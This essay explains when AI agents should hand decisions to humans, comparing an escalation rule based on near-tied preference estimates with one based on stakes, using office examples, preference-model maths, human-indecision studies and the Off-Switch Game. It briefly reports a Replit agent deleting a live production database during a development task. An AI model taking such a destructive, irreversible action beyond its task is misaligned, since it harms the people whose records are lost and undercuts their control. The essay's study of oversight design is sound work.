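# Escalating to Humans on Weak Preference Margins versus on High Stakes

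## What are the two rules for asking a human?

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to carry out tasks for people. It reads mail, edits files, places orders and changes records, often over many steps with nobody watching. Whoever runs the agent has to decide when it should stop and hand a decision to a person. Engineers call this handover escalation, and some researchers call it deferral. Escalating every decision saves nobody any work, but an agent that never escalates will sooner or later do harm that one question would have prevented.

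Two rules are common for deciding when an agent should escalate to a human. Under the margin rule, the agent escalates when its estimate of what people would prefer is close to a tie. Under the stakes rule, it escalates when a wrong action could do damage above a set level. Designers often mention the two rules together, but each rule escalates different decisions.

### Four decisions in one office

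Suppose a company gives an agent its office chores, and four choices come up on the same morning.

An agent has to book one of two meeting rooms. Both are free at ten and on the same floor, and each has eight chairs and a screen. If the agent books the worse one, someone will complain a little.

Two suppliers have bid for a one-year, $60,000 catering contract with no exit clause. The agent can predict which one the office manager would choose only barely better than a coin toss.

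The printer paper has run out. The agent can reorder the usual white paper or buy glossy photo paper at the same price. Nearly everyone would want the white, and the shop takes returns.

The last example is a database that costs $300 a month and that nobody seems to have opened since spring. Nearly anyone who looked at the logs would delete it, but if a yearly tax job still reads from it, deleting it would destroy records that nobody can rebuild.

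With some invented figures and thresholds, the two rules sort the morning's work like this:

| Decision | Estimated chance that people prefer the agent's choice | Possible damage | Margin rule (ask below 0.70) | Stakes rule (ask above $5,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting room | 0.55 | some grumbling | ask | act |
| Supplier | 0.55 | up to $60,000 | ask | ask |
| Printer paper | 0.95 | $40, refundable | act | act |
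| Database | 0.95 | $200,000 in lost records | act | ask |

The two rules give the same answer for the supplier and the paper, but different answers for the meeting room and the database. Under the margin rule, the agent interrupts someone to choose between two equally good rooms, yet it can delete the database without asking because the choice looks clear.

Something like the database example happened in July 2025, when an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live production database. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) attribute the deletion to a configuration that gave the agent write access to production resources during a development task. A margin rule would have helped only if the agent had been in doubt.

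So far the stakes rule looks better, but it also has an awkward case. A fifth chore could be the monthly payroll, which pays $200,000 to the same people in the same amounts as last month. Under the stakes rule, the agent stops to ask every month, even though it could hardly be surer of what the company wants.

### How a preference becomes a number

The margin rule needs a number for how close a choice is, which is estimated from choices people have already made. Developers show people two options, perhaps two draft replies to a customer, and record which one each person picks. People find this much easier than giving each draft a consistent mark out of ten. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, describe each record as a triplet of the context, the winning option and the losing option. A model then scores every option,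 and training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The result is a learned preference, an estimate of which option people would prefer, even for pairs nobody has compared yet.

The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. Take two options in the same context, and let d be the score of one minus the score of the other. The probability that a person prefers the one with the higher score is

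p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

When the scores are equal, d is 0 and p is one half. When d = 0.2, e^(−0.2) is about 0.82, so p = 1/1.82, or 0.55. When d = 3, e^(−3) is about 0.05, so p = 1/1.05, or 0.95. The last two values of p are the probabilities in the table. Doubling the gap from 3 to 6 only raises p to 0.998, because the curve flattens as the gap grows.

The preference margin is the distance from a tie. It can be expressed as the gap d or as the distance of p from one half, which is 0.05 for the meeting room and 0.45 for the database. Either measure works, since a threshold of 0.70 on the probability is the same as a threshold of about 0.85 on the gap.

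Only the differences between scores in the same context have meaning. If a developer adds ten to every score in a context, every probability stays the same, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that using the model does not commit anyone to the view that human values really are a single number. It treats the fitted scores as a proxy that developers have to check against new comparisons.

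The best argument for asking a human when the margin is small comes from Pukdee and colleagues, who show that a model puts two options in the right order whenever its error in estimating the gap between them is smaller than the true gap. If the estimate is off by 0.5, the model will still correctly order two options with a true gap of 3, but it may reverse two with a true gap of 0.2, and the agent then favors the option people like less. In an experiment on synthetic data, they respaced the true scores so that even the closest options were further apart, without changing the order. Models trained on the respaced scores ranked more pairs correctly and improved most on the pairs that had been closest, though the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew. A learned preference is therefore most likely to be wrong when two options are nearly tied, especially when data are scarce (though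 a near-tie can also arise because people disagree or don't mind either way).

The formula includes the chance of picking the wrong option but leaves out the consequences. The room and the supplier can therefore both have a probability of 0.55, even though their consequences differ by $60,000.

The margin rule also relies on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. A calibrated agent is right in 95% of the cases it rates at 0.95. If people side with an agent in only 80% of such cases, it is wrong one time in five, while its operators expect one in twenty. The margin rule sends none of these cases to a human, because the agent rates them as clear choices.

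### What a mistake costs and what a question costs

Stakes are the damage that a wrong action could do, including its size, its reach and whether anyone can undo it. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a set of test scenarios for agents, varies how much damage a mistake would do, whether the action is reversible and how visible it is to other people, one at a time. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. The agent can move a thumbnail image to the trash, where the user can recover it for 30 days, or delete it permanently. A sensible agent treats these two actions differently, even though the user's words and the file are the same in both cases.

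The two rules also need different inputs. A margin has to come from a model, while stakes can come from a list that people write in advance. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) argues that policy should define what counts as high impact and tie it to particular tools, so that the model does not have to guess from the wording of a request.

Escalating takes up a person's time and attention and causes delay, which must be weighed against the stakes of acting. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) builds its account of escalation on this comparison. In its set-up, a person delegates a yes-or-no decision to a language model, which predicts what the person would choose and then either acts on the prediction or hands the decision back. Handing it back takes some of the person's labour. Acting on a wrong prediction causes a larger loss, and acting on a right one causes none. The confidence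 the model needs before it acts depends on the ratio of that labour to that loss. In the meeting-room case, unlike in this set-up, asking is probably the greater burden, because reading the agent's question takes longer than walking to the other room.

Coverage is the share of cases that a system decides without a human. It doesn't show which cases those are. In the four-decision office, both rules have a coverage of one half, yet they disagree about half the decisions. In practice, the stakes rule may allow very high coverage. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, examined nearly a million actions that agents took through its programming interface and found that only 0.8% appeared irreversible. An agent that escalated only those would decide more than 99 cases in 100 by itself. The figure deserves some caution because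 Claude classified the actions and almost half of them came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo. It also leaves out reversible actions that do expensive damage before anyone reverses them.

### The "or" rule in current designs

Many designers don't choose between the rules. They join them with "or". Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, a long technical guide to building agents, gives the plainest version. The agent escalates if and only if at least one of these holds:

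- its estimated probability of success is below a confidence threshold
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions
- the cost exceeds the agent's autonomous spending limit

The probability of success is not quite the same as a preference margin, because an agent may know exactly what its user wants but doubt that it can deliver it. The two coincide when success just means picking the option the person would have picked, as it does for DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju.

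Other sources follow the same pattern in different words. *Think Before You Act* (2026) proposes that an agent escalate if a rule prohibits the action outright, if the action is irreversible, or if the agent is unsure whether it has permission. Atlassian's guide for users of its project-tracking software, *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira*, recommends requiring approval for actions that nobody can cleanly undo and automatically escalating decisions the agent is uncertain about. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, purchases above a user-set limit, and odd behaviour such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.

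OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* also has two triggers, though only the first closely matches one of the rules here. The agent should hand over actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high-stakes, at least until it has earned some trust. It should also hand over a task after exceeding a set number of failures, such as repeated failed attempts to work out what a customer wants. Repeated failure is evidence of doubt, but it appears only after the agent has already tried.

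Other guides use stakes alone and ignore the agent's confidence. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes, and requires stricter approval for financial transactions, data deletion and messages to outsiders. Such designs are common in shipped products. Wang and colleagues examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 ask users to approve individual operations while the agent is running. Sixteen let users limit what the agent can access, and 14 let them write policies for it.

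Both triggers appear in Anthropic's data on why Claude Code, its programming agent, stops work on its own. It stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13%. These stops resemble the margin rule, since they concern what Anthropic elsewhere calls "questions of preference or intent that only the user can settle". In 11% of cases the agent asked for approval or confirmation before acting, which is closer to the stakes rule. Another 12% were requests for missing passwords or access, which neither rule covers. Pochampally distinguishes questions that seek a fact, such as which of two identically named reports the user means, from questions that seek permission, such as whether to delete a file permanently.

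In the office example, an "or" rule sends the meeting room, the supplier and the database to a person and leaves the agent to buy paper. Coverage falls from one half to one quarter. Joining the triggers with "and" would raise it to three quarters, but then only the supplier contract reaches a human and the database is lost. Designers understandably prefer "or", since it is cautious and an engineer can explain after an accident which test failed. However, the agent asks at least as often as it would under either trigger alone, so the office still gets its question about the meeting room and its monthly question about the payroll.

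An "or" rule also keeps each threshold fixed whatever the other measurement shows. For example, the agent needs 0.70 confidence both to book a room and to sign a contract. This may be a mistake. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026), which covers agents that operate computers and robots, suggests that a slightly uncertain action may be worth attempting if the agent can reverse it, but the same uncertainty may be unacceptable if it can't. If that is right, the confidence an agent needs should rise with the damage its action could do, and the "or" rule roughly approximates a single rule that combines margin and stakes. If it is wrong, the two rules compete for limited human attention, and a designer has to decide which one gets priority.

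## What does a weak preference margin mean?

A small margin means that a model fitted to people's past choices gives two options similar scores. Several different situations can produce a small margin, and whether an agent should interrupt someone depends on which situation it is in.

In the office, the meeting room and the supplier choices both came out at 0.55. The rooms are equally good, so nobody minds much which one is chosen. The supplier figure could have at least three other causes. The agent may have seen the office manager choose between caterers only a few times. It may have learned from the whole staff, half of whom want the spicier menu and half of whom hate it. Or it may have learned from the manager alone, who keeps switching because one caterer cooks better and the other is always on time.

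Asking a human has a different effect in each case. If the agent asks about the rooms, the person doesn't mind either way. Where the agent has too little data, the answer gives it new information that it can reuse next year. Where the staff disagree, one person's answer decides who gets their way without resolving the disagreement. A manager who is torn may not have a preference yet, so the question makes them form one.

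### Too little data, or no difference to find

Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a formula for the number of judgments that a researcher needs to tell a real preference from a tie. If δ is the distance of the true probability from one half, the number is roughly

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

for a 90% chance of detecting the preference, at the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. At the supplier's 0.55, δ is 0.05 and n is about 1,050. At 0.70 it is only 66. No manager chooses caterers a thousand times. An estimate of 0.55 from 40 choices is compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 0.40 to 0.70, so the agent can't conclude that the manager is indifferent. Lee draws the same lesson for people who compare AI models: an inconclusive result often means too few votes, and doesn't show that the models are equally good.

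Real indifference exists and, as one would expect, is more common where measured margins are small. Lee counted the ties in votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where people compare the answers of two AI models and may declare a draw. Across pairs of models with at least 200 non-tie votes, the median share of ties was 11.4%. Among the pairs with a margin of 0.10 or less, it was 21.1%. Over all the pairs, the tie rate and the margin had a correlation of −0.575.

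Even in those close pairs, roughly four in five votes favored one model or the other, so most of the closeness comes from opposing votes that cancel out. This may be partly because each margin pools many different requests, so one model could win on code and the other on letters. More votes don't necessarily settle a close pair. When Lee followed pairs from their first 50 votes to 200 or more, every pair that started with a margin below 0.10 was still unresolved at the end, although few pairs were that close.

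Some of the cancelling happens within one person, who may choose differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test in which ten people compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They favored the same side in 73.9% of the cases where they had first called one answer "much better", but in only 58.6% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Random choices would agree about half the time. There were only 75 comparisons, so the difference between the two rates could be luck, but the researchers considered the "slightly better" judgments unreliable enough to leave out of their later tests.

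*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which examines training chatbots on human comparisons, describes a range of such answers. Some express a stable preference, some express a weak one that the way of asking helped create, and others have no preference behind them.

### Why the gap tracks agreement and not importance

Suppose a shop sells the same box of pens on two shelves, one cent cheaper on the left. If 99 people in 100 take the cheaper box, the fitted probability is 0.99 and the gap in scores is about 4.6. If a company must close one of its two offices and the staff split evenly over which, the fitted probability is 0.50 and the gap is zero. Using the gap to measure how much a choice matters would therefore rank saving one cent far above deciding which office to close.

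The reason is that each recorded choice counts as one vote, however strongly the chooser feels, and training adjusts the scores until they reproduce the vote shares. Developers often throw away what little they know about strength of feeling. For one of its datasets, *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts both "clearly better" and "slightly better" as one vote, and a tie as half a vote for each side. A label of 0.50 can therefore come from ten people who all call two answers equal or from ten who split evenly and feel strongly about their choices.

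Those datasets have a tie option, but *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that human preference datasets seldom let people say they are indifferent, since such an answer seems to carry no useful information about the two options. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) points out that it remains unclear what the pooled vote measures when several answers to the same request are acceptable.

### Disagreement as hidden context

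*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyzes mathematically what happens when people disagree. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the model's input, such as who is choosing or what instructions a particular group of raters received.

Their example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Its developers ask users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the chatbot learns to leave the grant out.

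Suppose 80% of the students are well off and lose 1 point each from the clutter, while the other 20% gain 20 points each from learning about the grant. The average effect of showing it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 20, a gain of 3.2 points. But 80% of the students vote against showing it, so the learned preference for leaving it out is 0.80. That is above the office's threshold of 0.70, so the agent would hide the grant without asking anyone.

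More data of the same kind won't fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the standard method ranks options by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. Because the average covers all the options, the learned gap between two of them depends partly on how each did against the rest, and the model can even rank an option above one that most people prefer to it. They also prove that any method that learns a fixed set of scores from such comparisons alone will, in some cases, fail to rank the options by average benefit, however many comparisons it gets. A designer therefore can't count on getting the stakes from preference data and needs another source for them.

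Disagreement itself is easier to detect. In place of a single score, Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a distribution of scores for each option. In one version it has a mean μ and a spread σ, and the predicted chance that people prefer option a to option b becomes

p = Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns zero into one half. If the two means are equal, p is one half whatever the spreads are, so votes on that pair alone can't show whether people disagree. The evidence comes from how each option does against others. A menu that half the staff love and half hate will lose about half its votes even to a dull menu. One that everybody finds fairly good will beat the dull menu nearly every time.

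The researchers tested this on a public dataset in which half the votes were about which answer was more helpful and half about which was less harmful. The answers accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with the helpfulness votes alone, and 77% with the harmlessness votes alone. When the researchers mixed the two sets without labeling them, the figure fell to 53%, a sign that a hidden factor was making the votes conflict. This conflict was unusually stark, and a milder one might be harder to detect.

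The spread doesn't shrink to zero as data accumulate, so it helps distinguish disagreement from a shortage of data. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also count one person's inconsistency as hidden context, so a divided staff and a single manager who answers inconsistently can look alike. Telling them apart requires recording who made each choice and asking the same people some of the questions twice.

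### What people mean when they flip a coin

When undecided people have to choose, their choices are recorded as preferences. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) tested how much this distorts the result. They asked people online which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given each patient's age, drinking and number of dependent children. Participants read that a patient who did not get the kidney would probably die within a year.

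In the first study, 62 people answered 15 such questions and could choose to "flip a coin". Another 60 answered the same questions but had to pick a patient. (An appendix gives the group sizes as 60 and 59.) The first group chose to flip the coin in 275 of 930 answers, or 30%.

If people flip a coin only when the patients seem equally deserving, then dropping the coin flips, or splitting them evenly, should reproduce the other group's result. Neither works:

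| Group and way of counting | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Popular patient's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coin | 751 | 149 | 83% |
| Coin available, flips dropped | 581 | 74 | 89% |
| Coin available, flips split evenly | 718.5 | 211.5 | 77% |

Both differences from the first row are statistically significant.

On one question, 35 of the 62 people who had the option chose to flip a coin, yet the group without that option voted 54 to 6 for one patient. A model fitted to those 60 votes would put the preference at 0.90, and an agent under the margin rule would act on it, although most people who could decline to choose did so. On another question, the group without a coin split by a much smaller margin, 42 to 18, yet only 9 people in the other group wanted the coin. McElfresh and colleagues also describe two patients who are identical except that one has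 three drinks a week and the other four. People who must choose overwhelmingly favor the lighter drinker, but most would rather flip a coin if given the option.

The second study looked at why people flip the coin. Each group had 132 participants, and each participant answered 40 questions about randomly generated patients. McElfresh and colleagues set aside 26 people who never used the coin and fitted eight models to the answers of the remaining 106, using half of each person's answers for fitting and half for testing.

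In the near-indifference model, people apply a margin rule to themselves. They score both patients and flip the coin if the gap is below a personal threshold. This model fitted best for 29 people, or 27%. A model in which people flip when both patients seem deserving was best for 22, and one in which they flip when neither does was best for 8. For another 11, the best fit was a seemingly absurd model in which people flip when one patient is much *more* deserving than the other. A model in which people flip unless one patient is better in every respect was best for nobody. A small neural network, which predicts choices without explaining them, was best for 30, and two simple baselines were best for the other 6.

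For most of these people, then, near-indifference did not best describe when they wanted to avoid deciding. The 27% shouldn't carry too much weight, since twenty answers per person are not many for picking the best of eight models, and the near-indifference model finished in the top three for 65 of the 106 people. It did better than any rival explanation, but it clearly doesn't explain every request for a coin, and a designer who treats all of them as ties will misread many.

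### Language models rarely take the coin

Many agents have no separate preference model and instead use a language model to predict what people would choose. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, on the same kind of kidney questions. Newer models have since replaced these and may behave differently.

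On a set of 14 questions without a coin-flip option, people went against the majority in 17% of their answers. Each model answered the set 60 times and went against its own usual choice in between 0.2% and 6% of its answers. Estimating the margin by running a model repeatedly and counting its answers would therefore show near-unanimity on questions that divide people. The models matched people when one patient was better in every respect, but on questions that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial, most models often favored the patient whom the human majority had rejected.

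When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models almost never used it. Other wordings, such as "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information", had little effect. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped the coin most often, but still far less often than people did.

Further training made models choose a coin flip more often, but it did less to teach them when people would choose one. The researchers trained four smaller models on 3,960 of the human answers from the earlier study. Before this training, none of the four ever chose the coin flip. Afterwards they chose it often, and the best of them predicted 66% of people's answers, up from 45%. But more than 60% of the models' coin flips were in cases where the person had picked a patient, and the models missed more than 75% of the flips that people made.

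Some of that mismatch is unavoidable because the prompts described the patients but not the person answering. If one person changes their answer on a pair that another decides at once, no single prediction can match both. An agent working for one office manager has the same problem. Until it has seen plenty of that manager's choices, it would ask about many things the manager finds easy and not ask about things the manager finds hard.

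### Options on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang doesn't regard being torn as noise. On Chang's account it can be the correct response to the options.

Chang's *Hard Choices* (2017) argues that two options can be unequal even when neither is better. Suppose someone tastes a lemon sorbet and an apple pie and finds neither tastier. The cook then improves the pie by adding whipped cream. If the two desserts had been equally tasty, the improved pie would now be tastier than the sorbet. But the taster may reasonably still find neither tastier, so the two weren't equal to begin with. Ignorance can't explain this, because the person has tried both and is the authority on what tastes good to them. The desserts are also comparable, since a large slice of pie would beat a thimbleful of sorbet. Chang calls the remaining relation parity, in which options are in the same neighborhood of value but differ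 in kind.

The same test applies to an office manager choosing between two caterers. If one caterer cuts its bid by $500 and the manager is still torn, the original bids weren't equally good. This doesn't prove they were on a par, because a manager who is unsure how good the food is might also stay torn. A fitted score can't represent the difference between parity and equality, because when two bids have the same score, any improvement to one puts it ahead. Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, makes this a general objection to machine learning, which needs a single number to optimize, and concludes that only people can settle such choices.

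In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang uses the distinction to advise when a machine should ask a human. Flipping a coin is permissible under uncertainty, because the choice is like one between two sealed boxes. It is also permissible when the options are incomparable, because the choice is then beyond the scope of reason, and when their ranking is indeterminate because a concept is vague. But if the options are on a par, flipping a coin is never "intrinsically" permissible, and the machine should "halt its processing and await human input".

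According to *Hard Choices*, a human can commit to an option here, which a coin can't do. Someone torn between law and philosophy can commit to the security of law or the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so create a reason they didn't have before. Chang has led a one-year project to build this into software, which Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes. In the main example, recruitment, the system flags the choice when two candidates are on a par, and the hiring committee says which values matter most. So far the project uses only toy models.

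Chang's division has some awkward consequences as a rule for escalation. It permits, but doesn't require, flipping a coin under uncertainty, where a human's answer may be most informative. It also covers many trivial choices, because *Hard Choices* allows that hairstyles and toaster ovens can be on a par, and an agent that halted at every such choice would be useless. The earlier paper is more lenient than the later one. It says that a person facing parity may rationally "drift", for example by taking the path of least resistance. If a person may drift into a legal career, it isn't obvious why an agent may not drift when choosing a toaster for them.

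### Can an agent recognize a hard choice?

Kangyu Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, agrees that people face choices in which neither option is better and the two aren't equal, but argues that agents built as optimizers can't identify them. Most such agents add up their objectives with fixed weights, and a weighted sum always ranks one option higher or ties them. Some instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but this treats far too many choices as hard. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake would both be on the list because each is better on at least one objective, yet nobody finds that choice hard.

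Wang also argues that an even split in a model's predictions can't identify a hard choice, because ignorance about which option is better and equality between the options produce the same split. This bears directly on the margin rule.

Wang admits that language models complicate the argument, since they can say that a choice is hard and explain why. But Wang replies that they are only predicting how people talk, and that training them to label hard choices reliably would take data in which people distinguish a hard choice from a tie and from plain uncertainty, which most people have never learned to do. The first point matters little for escalation, because a model could flag hard choices without understanding what makes them hard. The second is more serious, and the misplaced coin flips that Dickerson and colleagues found after training suggest that it is right, at least for small models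 trained on a few thousand examples.

Wang outlines a solution but does not test it. The agent would use several scoring models, each with slightly different but defensible weights, and treat the choice as hard when the models rank the options differently. Suppose one caterer gets 8 for price and 5 for food, and the other gets 5 for price and 8 for food. With 60% of the weight on price, the first wins by 6.8 to 6.2. With 60% on food, the second wins by the same score. If the first caterer's price score rises to 8.3, the models still rank the caterers differently, as they should if the choice is hard. Two identical meeting rooms would tie under every set of weights. This method can therefore distinguish hard choices from ties, which a single margin cannot, but somebody has to decide which weights are defensible, and a wide enough range would make almost every choice count as hard.

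Even if a system recognized hard choices perfectly, that wouldn't show that a human should step in. A self-driving car may meet many hard choices on one trip, and Wang points out that handing each of them to the driver would be dangerous and defeat the purpose of self-driving. Ordinary software has also made choices for people for decades without flagging the hard ones, and few have complained. These are good objections to applying Chang's rule universally, but they have less force against asking a human about a catering contract, which comes up once a year and can wait.

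### Settling near-ties at random

The simpler view is that near-ties are the best cases for a coin flip. If two options are about equally good, choosing the wrong one does almost no harm, while asking a question takes up somebody's time. McElfresh and colleagues report that many philosophers accept a coin flip between options of equal value, and their participants chose one for nearly a third of their answers even when deciding who should live. Wang sees nothing wrong with picking at random in less serious choices, such as between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona, though Chang would still find something wrong with it.

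Choosing at random has a further advantage when people disagree and face the same choice repeatedly. If 55% of the staff want one menu and the agent always orders it, the other 45% never get theirs. Flipping a coin or taking turns would be fairer.

The view depends on the options being close in value, and a small margin doesn't establish that. When the staff split evenly over which office to close, each side may stand to lose a great deal, and the vote only means that the losses would fall on different people. A coin toss might still be a fair way to decide, but the employees would expect a person to have chosen that method and to answer for it.

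Chang and the defenders of the coin disagree less here than they seem to. *Human in the Loop!* rules out flipping a coin only when the reason for flipping lies in how the options relate to each other. Chang sets aside outside reasons, such as saving time, and the burden of asking a human is one of these. So even someone who accepts parity can let an agent flip a coin over the toaster because the owner is busy. The same excuse would be unacceptable for the office closure because of the size of the possible loss, and Goodman observes that the size of a choice doesn't always match its difficulty. The margin alone therefore can't determine how much money a human's answer to a near-tie is worth.

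## When is a human's answer worth the interruption?

An answer from a human helps only if it changes what the agent does. If the agent was going to book the room on the left and the office manager says "left", the manager has lost two minutes and the booking is the same. The expected benefit of asking is the chance that the answer changes the agent's choice, multiplied by how much better the new choice is. The margin rule is based only on that chance, and the stakes rule is based roughly on the size of the improvement. An agent that could estimate both would ask whenever the expected benefit outweighed the interruption.

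### How sure an agent has to be

The simplest version of this calculation gives every error the same cost. It comes from pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters may refuse to read one it can't make out. C. K. Chow described the best rule for refusing in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). For an agent, let A be the cost of asking, L the loss from an error, and p the agent's calibrated probability of being right. Acting loses (1 − p) × L on average. Asking costs A, as long as the human always answers correctly. The agent should therefore act only when

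p > 1 − A / L

If an error is four times as bad as asking, the agent needs 75% confidence to act without asking. If it is a thousand times as bad, the agent needs 99.9%. The required confidence depends on the stakes, so no single margin threshold suits both decisions. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that, for a calibrated agent, any threshold other than the one set by the stakes has a higher expected loss.

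Suppose a question costs the company $5, about five minutes of somebody's time. To act without asking on the $60,000 catering contract, the agent would need to be 99.99% confident. It is only 55% confident, so it asks. For the $40 of printer paper, it needs 87.5% confidence and has 95%, so it orders the paper. With two options, the agent is always at least 50% confident in the one it prefers, so it should never ask when a question costs more than half as much as an error, as is the case with the meeting room.

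The payroll is a harder case. If a wrong payroll would lose the whole $200,000, the agent should pay it without asking only if it is more than 99.9975% sure, which allows one error in 40,000. A $5 question every month then looks more reasonable. The company would have to see about 120,000 payrolls in a row go through correctly to confirm from experience that the agent was that reliable, and at one a month that would take 10,000 years. But the company could probably recover most of a wrong payment. If a mistake costs $500, the agent needs to be only 99% sure, and it may well be if the payroll repeats last month's figures.

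Usually the agent only needs to know whether its confidence is above the threshold for asking a human. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if asking is a fifth as bad as an error, Chow's rule treats a 0.88 probability of being right the same as 0.96, because both are above the threshold of 0.80.

Chow's paper also shows that an operator can calculate an agent's error rate from how often it hands cases over to a human. Suppose the operator lowers the highest chance of error the agent may accept from 20% to 19%, and the agent then hands over another 1% of its cases. About a fifth of those would have been errors, so the error rate falls by about 0.2 percentage points. If the agent is calibrated, adding up such steps gives the whole error rate without anyone checking the answers.

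High stakes magnify the damage when an agent's confidence is biased. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that expected loss rises with any constant bias, because an agent that overstates its confidence by one point behaves as if its threshold were one point lower. If an error is as bad as asking four questions, such an agent acts when its true chance of being right is as low as 74%. Acting then has an expected loss of 1.04 questions, barely worse than asking one. If an error is as bad as asking a thousand questions, the agent acts when its true chance is as low as 98.9%, where the expected loss is 11 questions.

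### What an answer is worth

Chow's rule assigns the same penalty to every error. But in practice, an agent that picks the worse of two bids loses more when the gap between them is larger, and little when they are nearly equal.

Let D be the true value, in dollars, of the agent's favored option minus that of the other. The agent doesn't know D. Suppose its uncertainty follows a normal curve with mean m and spread s, where m is at least zero because the agent favors the option that looks better on average. If the agent doesn't ask, it takes its favorite and sometimes finds that D was negative. With a perfect answer, it switches in exactly those cases and saves the difference. The average saving, and so the value of the answer, is

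V = s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard normal curve at x, and Φ(x) is the area under the curve to the left of x. The agent's confidence that its favorite is really better is Φ(m/s).

The examples are choices between two brands of tea, two venues for the staff party, two phone contracts and two office leases. For the phone contracts, m is $2,000 and s is $1,000, so m/s is 2. Since φ(2) is 0.05399 and Φ(−2) is 0.02275, the human's answer is worth 1,000 × 0.05399 − 2,000 × 0.02275, or $8.49.

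| Decision | m | s | Agent's confidence | Value of a perfect answer | Margin rule (ask below 80%) | Stakes rule (ask above $10,000) | Calculation (ask above $5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tea | $0 | $1 | 50% | $0.40 | ask | act | act |
| Party venue | $0 | $1,000 | 50% | $399 | ask | act | ask |
| Phone contract | $2,000 | $1,000 | 97.7% | $8.49 | act | act | ask |
| Office lease | $2 million | $1 million | 97.7% | about $8,490 | act | ask | ask |

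The stakes column uses the loss in a one-in-a-thousand bad case, which is about $3 for the tea, $3,100 for the venue, $1,100 for the phones and $1.1 million for the lease.

The margin rule loses the most when it lets the agent sign the lease alone, which gives up an answer worth $8,485 more than it costs. The stakes rule gives up $394 on the venue. If a designer joins the two rules with "or", the agent wastes $4.60 by asking about tea and gives up $3.49 by not asking about phones, a total of about $8. The "or" rule therefore approximates the full calculation well for these four decisions. It does worse when small near-ties are common, since a thousand questions about tea would waste $4,600.

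The same formula gives the spread at which a $5 question pays for itself:

| Agent's confidence | m/s | Spread needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | $12.50 |
| 84% | 1 | $60 |
| 97.7% | 2 | $590 |
| 99.87% | 3 | $13,000 |
| 99.997% | 4 | $700,000 |

Even at a perfect tie, the agent should decide by itself if the spread is below about $12.50. At 99.87% confidence, it should still ask if the spread is above $13,000. The bottom rows depend heavily on the normal curve, which makes disasters very rare. Suppose there is also one chance in a thousand that the favored office is unusable and costs the company $20 million. That risk adds $20,000 to the value of a perfect answer about the lease, more than twice the original figure.

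The spread, s, measures how unsure the agent is about the difference in value, not how much money is involved. If the agent knew that one lease was better by exactly $2 million, s would be zero and an answer would be worth nothing. This is why asking about a routine payroll feels pointless even when it totals $200,000. A learned preference doesn't provide a value for s, and some harms can't be priced at all.

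### The Off-Switch Game

Research on AI safety arrived at the same quantity by asking why a machine would ever let a person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a game in which a robot has a plan whose value to the human, U, may be positive or negative. The robot's objective is to maximize U, but it is uncertain what U is. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

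A rational human stops only the harmful plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is then never worse than the best alternative, and strictly better if U could have either sign. The gain from waiting is the smaller of two amounts:

- the chance that the plan is good times its average benefit when it is
- the chance that the plan is bad times its average harm when it is

If the robot's uncertainty follows a normal curve, this gain equals V.

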